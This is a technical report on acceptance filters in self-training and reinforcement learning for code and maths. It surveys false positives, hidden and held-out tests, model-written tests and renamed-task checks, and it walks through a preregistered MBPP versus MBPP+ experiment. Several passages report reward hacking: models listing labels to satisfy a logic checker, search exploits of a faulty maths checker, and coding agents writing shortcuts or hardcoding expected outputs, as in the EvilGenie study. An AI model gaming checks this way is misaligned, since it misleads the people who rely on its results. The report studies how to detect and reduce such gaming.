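# Stricter acceptance filters in self-training: hidden tests, several verifiers and checks on reasoning

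## How a filter lets wrong solutions into self-training

Self-training improves a language model using its own output. The model writes solutions to a set of problems, a filter keeps the ones that look right, and developers train the model on those, which makes it more likely to write similar solutions. The method is common in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check a solution by comparing its final answer with an answer key or by running the program on a few tests. It saves developers from paying people to write worked solutions. Its weak point is the filter, because developers train the model on any wrong solution that gets through, just as they do on the right ones.

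The acceptance filter is the rule that decides which solutions enter the training set. A verifier is any program, model or person that judges a solution, and a filter may use several. Training without a filter can be worse than not training at all. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a project on long multi-step tasks, compared fine-tuning the model GLM-4.6 on its own samples with and without a filter. The model's average benchmark score fell to 0.205 without the filter and rose to 0.421 with it. It is harder to say how strict the filter should be, because a stricter one also rejects more good solutions.

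### The loop, from STaR onwards

The loop took its present form in 2022, when Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, in *STaR*. They used a few worked examples to prompt the model to write a rationale, the reasoning that comes before an answer, for every question in a dataset. A program compared each final answer with the answer key and dropped the rationales that ended in a wrong one. The model then retried the questions it had failed, with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale ended in that answer, they kept it and deleted the hint from the training example, as though the model had reasoned unaided. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on both batches of rationales, used the fine-tuned model to write the next round, and repeated this until accuracy levelled off.

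On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the finished model answered 72.5% correctly, against 60.0% for a GPT-J trained to give the answer directly. No part of the loop checks the rationale itself. The authors listed this as one of the method's advantages, but also noted that a bad rationale with a correct answer stays in the training data.

Later versions mostly drop the hint and sample more solutions. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as described in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several solutions to each problem, and the developers fine-tune the current model on those with the highest reward. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind ran a similar loop for a few rounds in *Beyond Human Data*. They had tried the hint and reported a "substantial increase in false positive solutions",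 meaning right answers with wrong reasoning. This is unsurprising, because the hint puts the answer in the prompt and any text that ends with that answer will pass.

Raising the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, is the other obvious way to get more training examples out of hard problems, and it also brings in more bad ones. When Zelikman and colleagues tried it, correct answers with incorrect reasoning became substantially more likely. On addition problems, the model's working drifted into nonsense and the model stopped improving.

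The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) describe discarding every run whose patch fails the tests as standard practice for coding agents. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses a round of rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning, with a filter that also favours questions on which the model's separate attempts agree.

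### Why a check accepts bad solutions

An answer check looks only at the final answer, so it can accept a solution whose reasoning is wrong. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check model solutions step by step, including those with correct final answers. They sorted the flaws into skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. In one case, the model assumed three values of an unknown function without justification and still reached the correct answer.

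Flawed reasoning reaches the right answer more easily on multiple-choice questions. A blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues note that crude heuristics such as word similarity raise that to about 30% on CommonsenseQA. A lucky guess is less likely when the answer is a free number, and *Self-Explore* (2024) argues that a correct number is then strong evidence of a sound rationale. The addition problems in STaR support this, since a faulty calculation there nearly always produced a wrong sum. But Wang and colleagues found their flawed solutions in competition mathematics, where answers are also mostly numeric. The argument seems to hold for short calculations and to weaken as problems get harder.

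A short test list can accept a wrong program because it tries only a few inputs, and the program may fail on all the others. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took programs that had passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and ran them on much longer test lists. At every level of model ability, some of these programs failed, and most of the failures came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. A program can also pass by an exploit, which satisfies the filter without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a logic benchmark whose checker checked only the predicted labels. After reinforcement learning, one model listed labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks instead of working out the rule.

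Filters also reject correct solutions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a probability problem whose answer key has 448/15625. The rule-based checker rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number.

### Rates, shares and the arithmetic between them

In this report, a solution is bad if it is wrong, cheats, or reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning, though studies differ in which of these they count. A false positive is a bad solution that the filter accepts, and a false rejection is a good solution that it rejects. The false-positive rate, written f, is the fraction of bad solutions that the filter accepts. The model trains on the accepted solutions, and the false-positive share is the fraction of them that are bad.

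Papers use these names for different quantities. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) divides the number of wrongly accepted solutions by the number of incorrect solutions, as f does here. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of accepted solutions and call the result the false positive rate, though it is a false-positive share. The paper with the probability problem divides by the total number of answers. Its language-model judge wrongly accepted 168 of 500 answers and wrongly rejected 81, which the paper reports as 33.6% and 16.2%. But if 81 correct answers were rejected, at most 419 of the 500 were incorrect, so the judge's f was at least 40%.

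To get from the rate to the share, one needs to know how often the model succeeds. Let a be the fraction of its samples that are good, and t the fraction of good samples that the filter accepts. Out of N samples the filter then accepts atN good ones and (1 − a)fN bad ones, and so

false-positive share = (1 − a)f / (at + (1 − a)f).

In this example, a filter accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and it is applied to 1,000 samples from an easier task and 1,000 from a hard one. A stricter version accepts only 2% of wrong solutions and still accepts 95% of correct ones.

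| Samples | f | Good accepted | Bad accepted | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 good, 600 bad | 10% | 380 | 60 | 13.6% |
| 50 good, 950 bad | 10% | 47.5 | 95 | 66.7% |
| 400 good, 600 bad | 2% | 380 | 12 | 3.1% |
| 50 good, 950 bad | 2% | 47.5 | 19 | 28.6% |

The hard task starts with 19 bad samples for every good one. The first filter rejects nine in ten bad solutions, but two-thirds of the resulting training set is still bad. If the filter accepted only a fifth as many bad solutions, they would still make up more than a quarter of the set. To bring their share below 10%, f, the fraction of bad solutions the filter accepts, would have to fall to about 0.56%.

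Averaging over the two tasks hides this difference. Under the better filter, 6.8% of all accepted solutions are bad, which many developers might accept, but the figure for the hard task alone is 28.6%. Easy problems lower the average further because they supply most of the accepted solutions. In a counting-task experiment in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), 34 of 100 problems were hard for the model, and they contributed only 595 of the 7,961 samples kept. This limits how much hard problems can spoil the whole set, but it also means that whatever the model learns about them comes from a small part of the data, where an imperfect filter leaves a much higher share of bad solutions.

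False rejections also affect the share of bad solutions, because they lower t. If the stricter filter with f at 2% accepted only 60% of good solutions, the hard task would yield 30 good and 19 bad, so 38.8% of the accepted solutions would be bad. A filter that cuts f and t in the same proportion shrinks the training set without changing that share.

Real data show the pattern the formula predicts. Stroebl and colleagues found that the weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. They suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well, but some of this difference would appear even if the filter accepted every model's wrong programs at the same rate. Wang and colleagues found that, among solutions with correct answers, a larger share were flawed on harder mathematics benchmarks than on easier ones.

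The formula treats f and t as fixed, but both vary. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) objects that an average rate doesn't show where correct answers are lost. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier that works without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. In the hard example, lowering t to 51% while keeping f at 10% would raise the share of wrong solutions among those accepted from 66.7% to 78.8%. A stronger model also does not guarantee a cleaner training set. The same verifier's f rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the solutions got stronger, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

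### What the filter accepts and what the model learns

All of this describes a fixed pool of samples, which anyone can measure by reading the accepted solutions or running more tests on them. To learn how training on those solutions affects a model, one has to train models through different filters and test them with checks that weren't used for acceptance. Unrelated mistakes may do little harm, but a model can learn to repeat a trick that works on many problems. Accepted errors may or may not become more common as training continues. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. They also find that a more accurate verifier doesn't reliably produce a better model. In one of their cases, a checker far more accurate than the rule-based one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

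That case, like most of the evidence they survey, comes from online reinforcement learning. It also samples solutions and scores them with a verifier, but it updates the model continually and samples again from the updated model. In its most common form, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes a group of solutions to one problem. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, and solutions further from the average count more.

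Zelikman and colleagues showed that STaR, a self-training method, approximates a reinforcement learning objective with the failed samples left out. Both methods reinforce whatever the verifier accepts, so any loophole that reinforcement learning finds in a set of tests also exists for self-training.

Training methods differ in how strongly they reinforce a wrong solution that passes the filter. If one bad solution in a group of eight passes and the other seven fail, GRPO gives it seven times the weight of a passing solution in a group where seven pass, so a lone false positive on a hard problem has a large effect. Plain self-training counts every accepted solution once. If all eight pass by the same exploit, GRPO gets no training signal from the group because the rewards are all equal, whereas self-training trains on all eight. When the filter rejects a good solution, online training pushes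 the model away from it, while self-training only leaves it out of the training data.

An exploit that appears once in a thousand samples can become more common over hundreds of updates if the model is resampled as it trains, but a single round of self-training uses only what the starting model wrote. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on one synthetic task, using one small model and the same problems and verifier. GRPO, which resampled at each of 300 steps, reached 77.8% on test problems, while fine-tuning on one draw from the base model reached 66.9%. Three rounds of resampling closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. Xiong and colleagues, whose version of rejection sampling drew from the current model throughout, found a narrower gap on mathematics, 52.3% against 56.3%, and nearly closed it with a refinement that still trained only on accepted samples. Results from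 online reinforcement learning are therefore a better guide to self-training that resamples often than to training on a single filtered batch.

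## Adding and hiding tests: how far false positives fall

The most direct way to lower f, the fraction of bad solutions that a filter accepts, is to run each program on more tests. A test is an input paired with the output that a correct program gives for it. A computer can generate thousands of new inputs, but many make bad tests. The input may break the problem's rules, or the expected output may be wrong, and the filter then rejects good programs.

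In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the benefits and drawbacks of such an extension in unusual detail. They started from CodeContests, a collection of about 12,000 competition problems that Google DeepMind published in 2022 alongside AlphaCode, its program-writing system. CodeContests was itself an early attempt to extend tests in this way. Its makers added a large number of machine-made tests to the competitions' own, many of them produced by altering existing inputs.

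That attempt left many faults. Chambon and colleagues cite a 2025 check by the makers of CodeContests+, a revised version, who reported that only 67.1% of the altered inputs obeyed the rules of their problem. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly every correct submission. In *CodeHacker* (2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues ran human submissions to 1,000 problems through the original tests, leaving out the invalid inputs. The tests accepted 99.0% of the correct submissions, but also 23.7% of the wrong ones.

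### Cleaning a training set

Chambon and colleagues wanted to train models to write fast programs by online reinforcement learning, and with weak tests, fast but wrong programs would have been rewarded. To compare the old and new tests, they ran both on human submissions that CodeContests labels as correct or incorrect, so their figures on the tests involve no training.

They first removed problems that overlapped with evaluation benchmarks or had unclear statements. They then kept only problems with both correct and incorrect Python submissions, because they needed correct programs to confirm each new test and incorrect ones to show what it catches. After they reran the submissions to confirm the labels, 3,928 of the original 12,275 problems remained.

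For each of these problems, a language model read the problem and one correct human solution and wrote a short program that generates 15 inputs. It did this ten times per problem, for up to 150 candidate tests. The expected outputs came from running up to ten correct human solutions on the inputs, not from the model. A batch of 15 was kept only if at least two solutions agreed on every output. About 90% of the problems received at least one batch, for a total of 430,215 tests.

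To see what the new tests did, the researchers drew 300 problems at random, of which 257 had received tests.

| 257 problems | Original tests | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false-positive rate | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Median false-positive rate | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| Problems with a rate above 5% | 81 | 27 |
| Problems with a rate above 20% | 43 | 8 |
| Correct solutions accepted (mean) | 99.99% | 89.98% |

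These rates are values of f. The mean and median differ because a minority of badly tested problems produced most of the false positives. On 137 of the 257 problems, the new tests did not change the false-positive rate.

The new tests also rejected one in ten solutions that had counted as correct. This loss was uneven too. Among the 134 problems that lost correct solutions, the median loss was 6.4 percentage points, but 20 problems lost more than half. Some of these rejections were justified. On one problem, the tests rejected 26 wrong programs and three supposedly correct ones that turned out to have bugs. But on another, although f fell from 5.26% to zero, the inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time and only 11.76% still passed. On a third, an input broke the problem's rules and more than half of the correct programs failed.

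If a model's own samples behaved like these human submissions, the new tests would still make the training set purer, despite rejecting some correct solutions. On a task where 5% of the samples are correct, the false-positive share would fall from 61% to 31%. It would fall to 29% if the new tests rejected no correct solutions, so rejecting them mainly makes the training set smaller. On a task where 40% of the samples are correct, the share would fall from 11% to 3.4%.

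All these figures are for the raw tests. Before training, the researchers removed generated tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out, or more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong output. They capped the deletions per problem so that they could not keep a bad problem by deleting most of its new tests. They then dropped every problem that kept fewer than five of its correct solutions, lost more than a quarter of them, or still accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. This removed 867 of the 3,928 problems, or 22%.

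Dropping problems lowers the average false-positive rate without improving any tests, and Chambon and colleagues warn that it can skew the set towards easy problems. Problems that many programs almost solve are hard to test, but they are also the ones a model can learn the most from. The generator fails on some of these too. In a closer look at 50 problems, it produced no usable tests for ten. Four of those ten had false-positive rates between 11.5% and 61%, and the researchers could only drop them.

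Human submissions are also an imperfect substitute for a model's samples. A contestant's wrong program is usually an honest mistake, but a model in training may produce other kinds of mistakes, including exploits. These figures don't show how many of those the new tests would reject.

### Tests that the model writes itself

The method requires correct human solutions, which most tasks outside programming contests lack. Developers can instead ask a model to write whole tests, including the expected outputs. If the same model wrote the program, its tests may repeat its misunderstandings of the task.

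Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this happens. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task in three Python benchmarks. They excluded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task kept the wrong program that failed the fewest. A model then wrote tests, either continuing the conversation that contained the faulty program or starting a new one with only the task description. The researchers counted a fault as caught if the faulty program failed a test that the benchmark's reference program passed.

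Tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught 25%. The gap appeared in all five models and ranged from 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points. Showing the model its code in a new conversation lowered the share of faults caught by a similar amount, and asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests did not restore it. Writing more tests did not help either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 could see the code and checked its own work, it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but still caught fewer faults.

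The weak point seems to be the expected output. Tests written from the description often included fewer inputs that made the faulty program misbehave, yet they caught more of the faults. A model that can see the code apparently tends to record what the code returns as the expected output, so the test accepts the faulty behaviour. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supports this reading. Language models in that study received inputs that trigger the fault and an explicit description of the right behaviour, but their tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. Both studies selected faults that are hard to find, so neither figure is a typical catch rate.

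An older comparison, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), also reports that wrong programs pass more of the model's tests when the model has seen the wrong code. Its results suggest that code the model wrote itself misleads it less, which would make the problem less serious for self-training, though Konstantinou and colleagues found a clear loss with model-written code. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) notes that the common practice of discarding every generated test that the current program fails can make things worse, because it may remove exactly the tests that expose the fault.

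None of these studies trained a model on the outcome. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) did, in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, using self-training with answer keys instead of tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to read "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote short task descriptions and matching programs, and each program's output became the answer key. It attempted every task eight times from the description alone and was trained on the attempts that agreed with the key.

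At the start of one run, the key contained the misreading on all 431 tasks of this kind that the researchers could check. After three rounds of training, the model gave the right answer on at most 3% of its attempts at separate test questions in all four runs. In a second version of the experiment, the original model, without the planted error, wrote the programs behind the key, and the figure rose to between 23% and 58%. This is a best case, because the researchers knew that the original model did not share the mistake.

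Even a correct answer key did not always help. The filter kept only tasks that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight, so when the model makes a mistake on nearly every attempt, almost no tasks are left to train on. In one run of six rounds, the rate of another planted error, counting "the k-th smallest" from zero, barely changed. The models that unlearned the "at most" error also picked up a new one. When a list did not contain the limit itself, they increasingly counted the next value above it, and by the third round they did so on 18% to 38% of attempts. The researchers noticed this only because they had included questions for which the old misreading gives the right answer.

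### Aiming tests at wrong solutions

A randomly generated input exposes a fault only by chance. Shi and colleagues instead start from a particular wrong program that passes the existing tests. Their system, CodeHacker, is a language-model agent that reads the program, runs small experiments on it to confirm a suspected weakness, and then writes code that generates an input to make it fail. A trusted solution supplies the expected output, and a separate program checks that the input obeys the problem's rules. The results below are for the 1,000 problems where the judge only compares outputs.

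| Tests | Wrong submissions accepted | Correct submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 99.0% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 96.0% |
| CodeContests+ with targeted tests | 3.7% | 95.9% |

The targeted tests removed about three-quarters of the false positives that CodeContests+ had left, and rejected almost no correct submissions. Careful input checks probably explain much of the difference from the ten-point loss that Chambon and colleagues saw before filtering. On problems with more than one valid output, f fell from 16.0% to 4.0%, again with few correct submissions rejected.

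The gain is likely to be smaller on new programs, because the agent appears to have built its tests against wrong submissions from the same pool used for scoring. On fresh model solutions, the stricter tests rejected only about 2% of the programs by DeepSeek V3.2 that had passed the old tests, and about 7% of those by the weaker Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The search also needs a capable model. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of its target programs with its reasoning mode on, but only 23.8% with it off.

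A developer can also look for weak spots in the checking program before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes how to do this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Here, most of the inputs are wrong answers that look right, such as a response that mentions the correct number but concludes with another. The developer runs each input through both the checker and a stricter reference version, then inspects those that only the checker accepts.

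The experiments used checkers with deliberately planted bugs and trained no language model. On toy programming tasks, a checker that counted printed text as a result accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Checking only the function's return value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. The zero applies only to the generated cases.

The open-source tool math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers under the author's strict rule for final answers. A narrower checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct ones, although it could read fewer answers. The tool jsonschema, which checks the format of structured data, accepted none of 80 wrong responses, but only because it could not read any of them. Its f of zero is therefore not evidence of strictness, so a developer needs to run correct solutions through the checker as well.

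### Hidden tests and held-out tests

Developers can also hide tests from the model. This stops the model from copying a test's expected output into a program, but a hidden test still affects what the model learns because it is used to select solutions for the training set. Held-out tests play no part in that selection and are used only to measure how many incorrect solutions the filter accepted.

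Suppose that half of a model's programs are right, 45% are wrong in ways that the hidden tests catch, and 5% are wrong in ways that they miss. The filter accepts 55 of every hundred programs, and five of those are wrong. If training made the model reproduce exactly the mixture of accepted programs, all of its programs would pass the hidden tests in the next round, but one in eleven would still be wrong. More rounds with the same tests would change nothing, since the filter would accept every program. Real training is less exact, but it moves the model towards this result, so the pass rate on the hidden tests increasingly overstates the improvement. Held-out tests avoid this problem as long as nobody uses them for selection, but they lose some of their independence if developers keep choosing filters or model versions based on held-out scores.

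A model can learn to exploit a checker without seeing the tests, because it can learn from which answers are accepted. In the fuzzing experiments, a simple search that received only the faulty maths checker's verdicts found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. The search chose from a fixed list of answer templates, which made the task much easier than it would be for a model writing freely.

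How much a held-out test reveals also depends on its source. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They expected a program that passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones to be the result of cheating. They reviewed flagged solutions by hand and assumed the rest were legitimate. The experiment involved no training.

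The held-out tests were poor at detecting cheating. On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine programs passed all the visible tests and then failed a held-out one. Five were shortcuts, and the other four were honest attempts that missed a special case or ran too slowly. The researchers found that model judges were better at distinguishing shortcuts from honest attempts. Filtering is easier, though, because an acceptance filter should reject failing programs whether or not they are honest.

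Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 70 programs that passed the visible tests, but nine of them were shortcuts or honest failures. The held-out tests caught six of the nine, so filtering on those tests as well would have cut the false-positive share from about 13% to under 5%. The other three programs used rules of thumb that worked for most inputs in the test list but did not solve the problem in general. The held-out tests were a random part of the same list, so they had the same gaps. Holding out part of a list can expose programs that have memorised the visible tests, but it is little help against programs that exploit gaps in the whole list.

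EvilGenie also included nine problems with faulty tests, which broke the stated rules or accepted only one of several valid outputs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, hardcoded expected outputs on four of these nine, but on only one of the 145 sound problems. If a test rejects every honest solution, a filter using it would collect only programs that copy the expected output. Hiding the test would prevent the copying, but the problem would then contribute no training examples.

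### The same problem under new names

A developer can get a more independent check by changing the problem so that a real solution still works. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this for the logic benchmark on which models listed labels instead of working out the rule. Each task gives descriptions of trains and labels showing which ones travel east. The model has to find a general rule, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. The original checker also accepted a plain list of the eastbound trains.

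The researchers' stricter check renames every train and car, leaves colours and other properties unchanged, and applies the model's original answer to the renamed task. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of old train names matches nothing. The check also catches lists written as rules, with one named car after another as alternatives. In principle it rejects no good solutions, because a general rule does not depend on names.

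Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with online reinforcement learning, one with each checker. In the run with the original checker, they also scored the answers on the renamed tasks as a held-out test, without using those scores for training. The training reward and the held-out score rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept climbing while the held-out score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale.

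In the other run, the reward was based on the renamed tasks, and the gap stayed near zero because listing labels no longer earned any reward. But since the renamed tasks were used in training, the near-zero gap doesn't rule out shortcuts that still work after renaming. Finding those would take another check not used in training. The experiment also covers only one type of puzzle, with an obvious set of names to swap, and a developer would have to find a comparable change for each new kind of task.

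## MBPP and MBPP+: training the same model on weak and on stronger tests

Most of the studies above tested a fixed pool of programs and did not train a model on the results. In July 2026, a researcher published an experiment that trained the same model on data accepted by a weak filter and, separately, on data accepted by a stronger one. The researcher preregistered the experiment, writing down the main questions and decision rules before collecting any data.

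The tasks come from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), one of the two benchmarks on which Stroebl and colleagues found accepted programs that failed longer test lists. MBPP contains 974 short Python tasks for beginners, each with a description, a reference solution and three tests (*daVinci-LLM*, 2026). MBPP+, from the EvalPlus project, covers 378 of these tasks and adds about 105 tests to each. EvalPlus generates new inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs, a method that *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs.

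### Two sets of tests, one set of tasks

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, an open coding model. The researcher trained one copy with rewards from the original MBPP tests and another with rewards from the extra tests. Both copies had the same 250 tasks, random seed and amount of compute. Training lasted 400 steps and used GRPO, which is online reinforcement learning, not filtered fine-tuning. The researcher repeated the pair of runs with five different seeds.

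To compare the trained models, the researcher held out the other 128 MBPP+ tasks and added 164 from HumanEval+, the EvalPlus extension of HumanEval. Each model wrote eight programs per task, and the researcher judged their correctness by the extra tests alone.

In the runs with stronger tests, the extra tests replaced the original ones. On 313 of the 378 tasks, the two sets share no tests, so a program can pass all the extra tests and still fail one of the original three. Across all the runs with stronger tests, including the replications described below, 987 of 70,431 rewarded samples (1.4%) failed an original test.

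Adding tests to a filter can only make it stricter, but this experiment replaced the tests, which can also let in programs that the old ones rejected. It therefore doesn't show exactly what adding the extra tests would do. Its scores also differ from ordinary MBPP+ scores, which usually require a program to pass both sets. The practical difference seems small. When the researcher rescored the held-out programs of two further models on both sets together, pass rates fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and by nearly the same amount whichever tests the model had trained on.

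### Higher rewards, similar models

On the held-out tasks, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on average. The researcher had decided in advance to count the weak tests as acceptable if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 points or more. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, so the weak tests met this criterion.

The margin was generous, though, because training improved the models by only about two points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+). A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment rules out a large drop in the final score, but the weak tests could still have prevented a fair part of the possible improvement.

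During training, the weak tests made the model look much better than it was. Its average reward was 8.37 points higher than in the runs with stronger tests, but almost none of this lead carried over to the held-out tasks, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have picked the wrong filter.

The inflated reward came from false positives, which in this experiment are samples that pass the original tests but fail an extra one. The paper describes false positives as 8.82% of the rewarded samples, but its other numbers fit only if they were 8.82% of all samples. In the runs with stronger tests, 50.42% of all samples earned a reward, and adding the 8.37 points gives 58.79% for the weak tests. In the runs with weak tests, 49.97% of all samples passed both sets of tests, which leaves 8.82% of all samples as false positives.

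The false-positive share, which counts only rewarded samples, was therefore about 15%. This agrees with the 14.5% and 15.2% that the paper reports for the start and end of training. The rate f was 17.6%, if every sample that failed at least one of the two test sets counts as bad. The experiment gives no comparable f for the extra tests, because those tests were used to label the samples.

### Finding the weak tests before training

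Before training, the researcher looked for tasks where wrong programs would earn rewards. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and the researcher ran the original tests and the extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is the fraction of programs that fail an extra test among those that pass the original tests. If eight programs pass the original tests and four of them fail an extra test, the task's leakiness is 50%.

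This check predicted well which tasks would have a high share of false positives during training. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its false-positive share was 0.80, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed the figure. About two-thirds of the tasks had no measured leak, and among the rest the correlation was 0.92.

The false positives were concentrated in a minority of tasks. On the 77 training tasks with a measured leak, 45.9% of the rewarded samples were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The researcher estimates that repairing the tests of 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

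The check is less reliable on hard tasks, where few of the 16 programs pass the original tests. In the main experiment and in each replication, one task had a leakiness of zero based on four or fewer passing programs, but more than half of its rewarded samples during training were false positives. For 21 training tasks, the check gave no result because none of the 16 programs passed. Samples from the training runs later revealed false positives on 74 tasks whose measured leakiness was zero. A developer would need to draw more samples on hard tasks before trusting a leakiness of zero.

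Over all tasks, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. If a developer used all the programs that passed the original tests as the first training set for self-training, roughly that share of the set would be false positives. The experiment doesn't show how fine-tuning on such a set would affect the model.

### How many false positives were really wrong

Some of the extra tests are faulty, so the researcher classified all 2,821 false positives from the five runs with weak tests, using written rules for each task. After several revisions of these rules, 47.57% of the false positives counted as genuinely wrong code. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of them come from the same few tasks.

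The rest included many correct programs that the extra tests rejected. One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string, but its reference solution has a bug, so 48 of its 102 extra tests have the wrong expected output. For the string "Aaa", the expected output is 0 instead of 1. Another task accepts only whole numbers, but three of its extra tests use decimals, which crash many correct programs. Some programs were correct but too slow for the largest inputs, and others followed a reasonable reading of an unclear task description that differed from the reference solution's.

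These faults make the comparison harder to interpret. On the task with the capital letters, a correct program could not earn a reward in the runs with stronger tests. The held-out tasks come from the same source and probably have similar faults, which would add errors to both models' scores. Cleaner extra tests might have helped the model more. The weak tests were also less harmful than the false-positive share of 15% suggests, since only about 7% of the samples rewarded for passing them were confirmed to be wrong.

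### Errors the untrained model already made

Training could have made the rewarded errors more common. In 11.9% of the GRPO groups with at least one passing sample, every passing sample was a false positive, so in those groups training reinforced only programs that had failed an extra test.

Yet false positives did not become noticeably more common. Their share of the rewarded samples rose from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. Both figures are close to the 15.3% the researcher measured before training.

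The model also showed no sign of having settled on a particular trick. On the task with the largest persistent group of false positives, the researcher counted 55 genuinely wrong programs, all different. A model that had memorised one rewarded program would have repeated it. The researcher also searched for signs of cheating and found none. But different programs can share the same mistaken idea, so this evidence doesn't rule out that the model learned one.

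The strongest evidence that the filter selected errors the models already made comes from models that had not been through this training. The researcher chose 11 tasks on which the false positives tended to produce the same wrong output. The untrained versions of all three models then wrote new programs for these tasks, and the researcher kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11 tasks, these programs gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' false positives did. Among all the programs from the untrained models, including those that the original tests rejected, the wrong output was less common on every task.

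The two exceptions may reflect an effect of training. On one, the typical wrong output appeared in half of the untrained models' false positives and in 94.5% of the trained models'. The count of nine also depends on how the three models are combined. It falls to seven if all their programs are pooled, and rises to ten if models with fewer than five false positives on a task are left out.

The results suggest that the weak tests mostly selected mistakes the model was already making. Helff and colleagues saw a growing gap with their logic puzzles, but there one loophole worked on every task, so what the model learned on one puzzle also worked on the others. MBPP's tests miss different errors on different tasks, and an error that passes on one task usually does not help on the next. That may be why the errors did not spread here, although researchers disagree about how often accepted errors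 grow under other conditions.

### Two more models and a longer run

The researcher repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using five seeds for each set of tests. The researcher again set the criteria for a successful replication before any of the new data existed.

| | Qwen, 1.5 billion | DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and false-positive share in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
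| False-positive share on leaky tasks minus share on other tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives confirmed as wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The main findings about training held for both models. The 62.8% for Llama is the least certain figure in the table, because the researcher checked that model's false positives less thoroughly. Leakiness correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between models, so wrong programs from different models tended to pass the same weak tests. Repairing a task's tests for one model should therefore help others too.

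The held-out results were less consistent. With Qwen, the stronger tests seemed to help on the 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, where the gain was 1.6 points, compared with about zero on the other 81 MBPP tasks. But the researcher made this comparison only after seeing the data, and five tasks produced 60% of the gain. With DeepSeek, the models trained on the weak tests did 1.4 points better on such tasks. With Llama, the results on held-out MBPP tasks were too noisy to rule out an overall loss of 1.5 points.

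To check whether the errors needed more than 400 steps to spread, the researcher also trained DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps, with three new seeds for each set of tests. The main measure was the share of groups in which every passing sample was a false positive, because training on these groups reinforces only suspect programs. This share did not rise in either model, even though both kept improving on the tasks.

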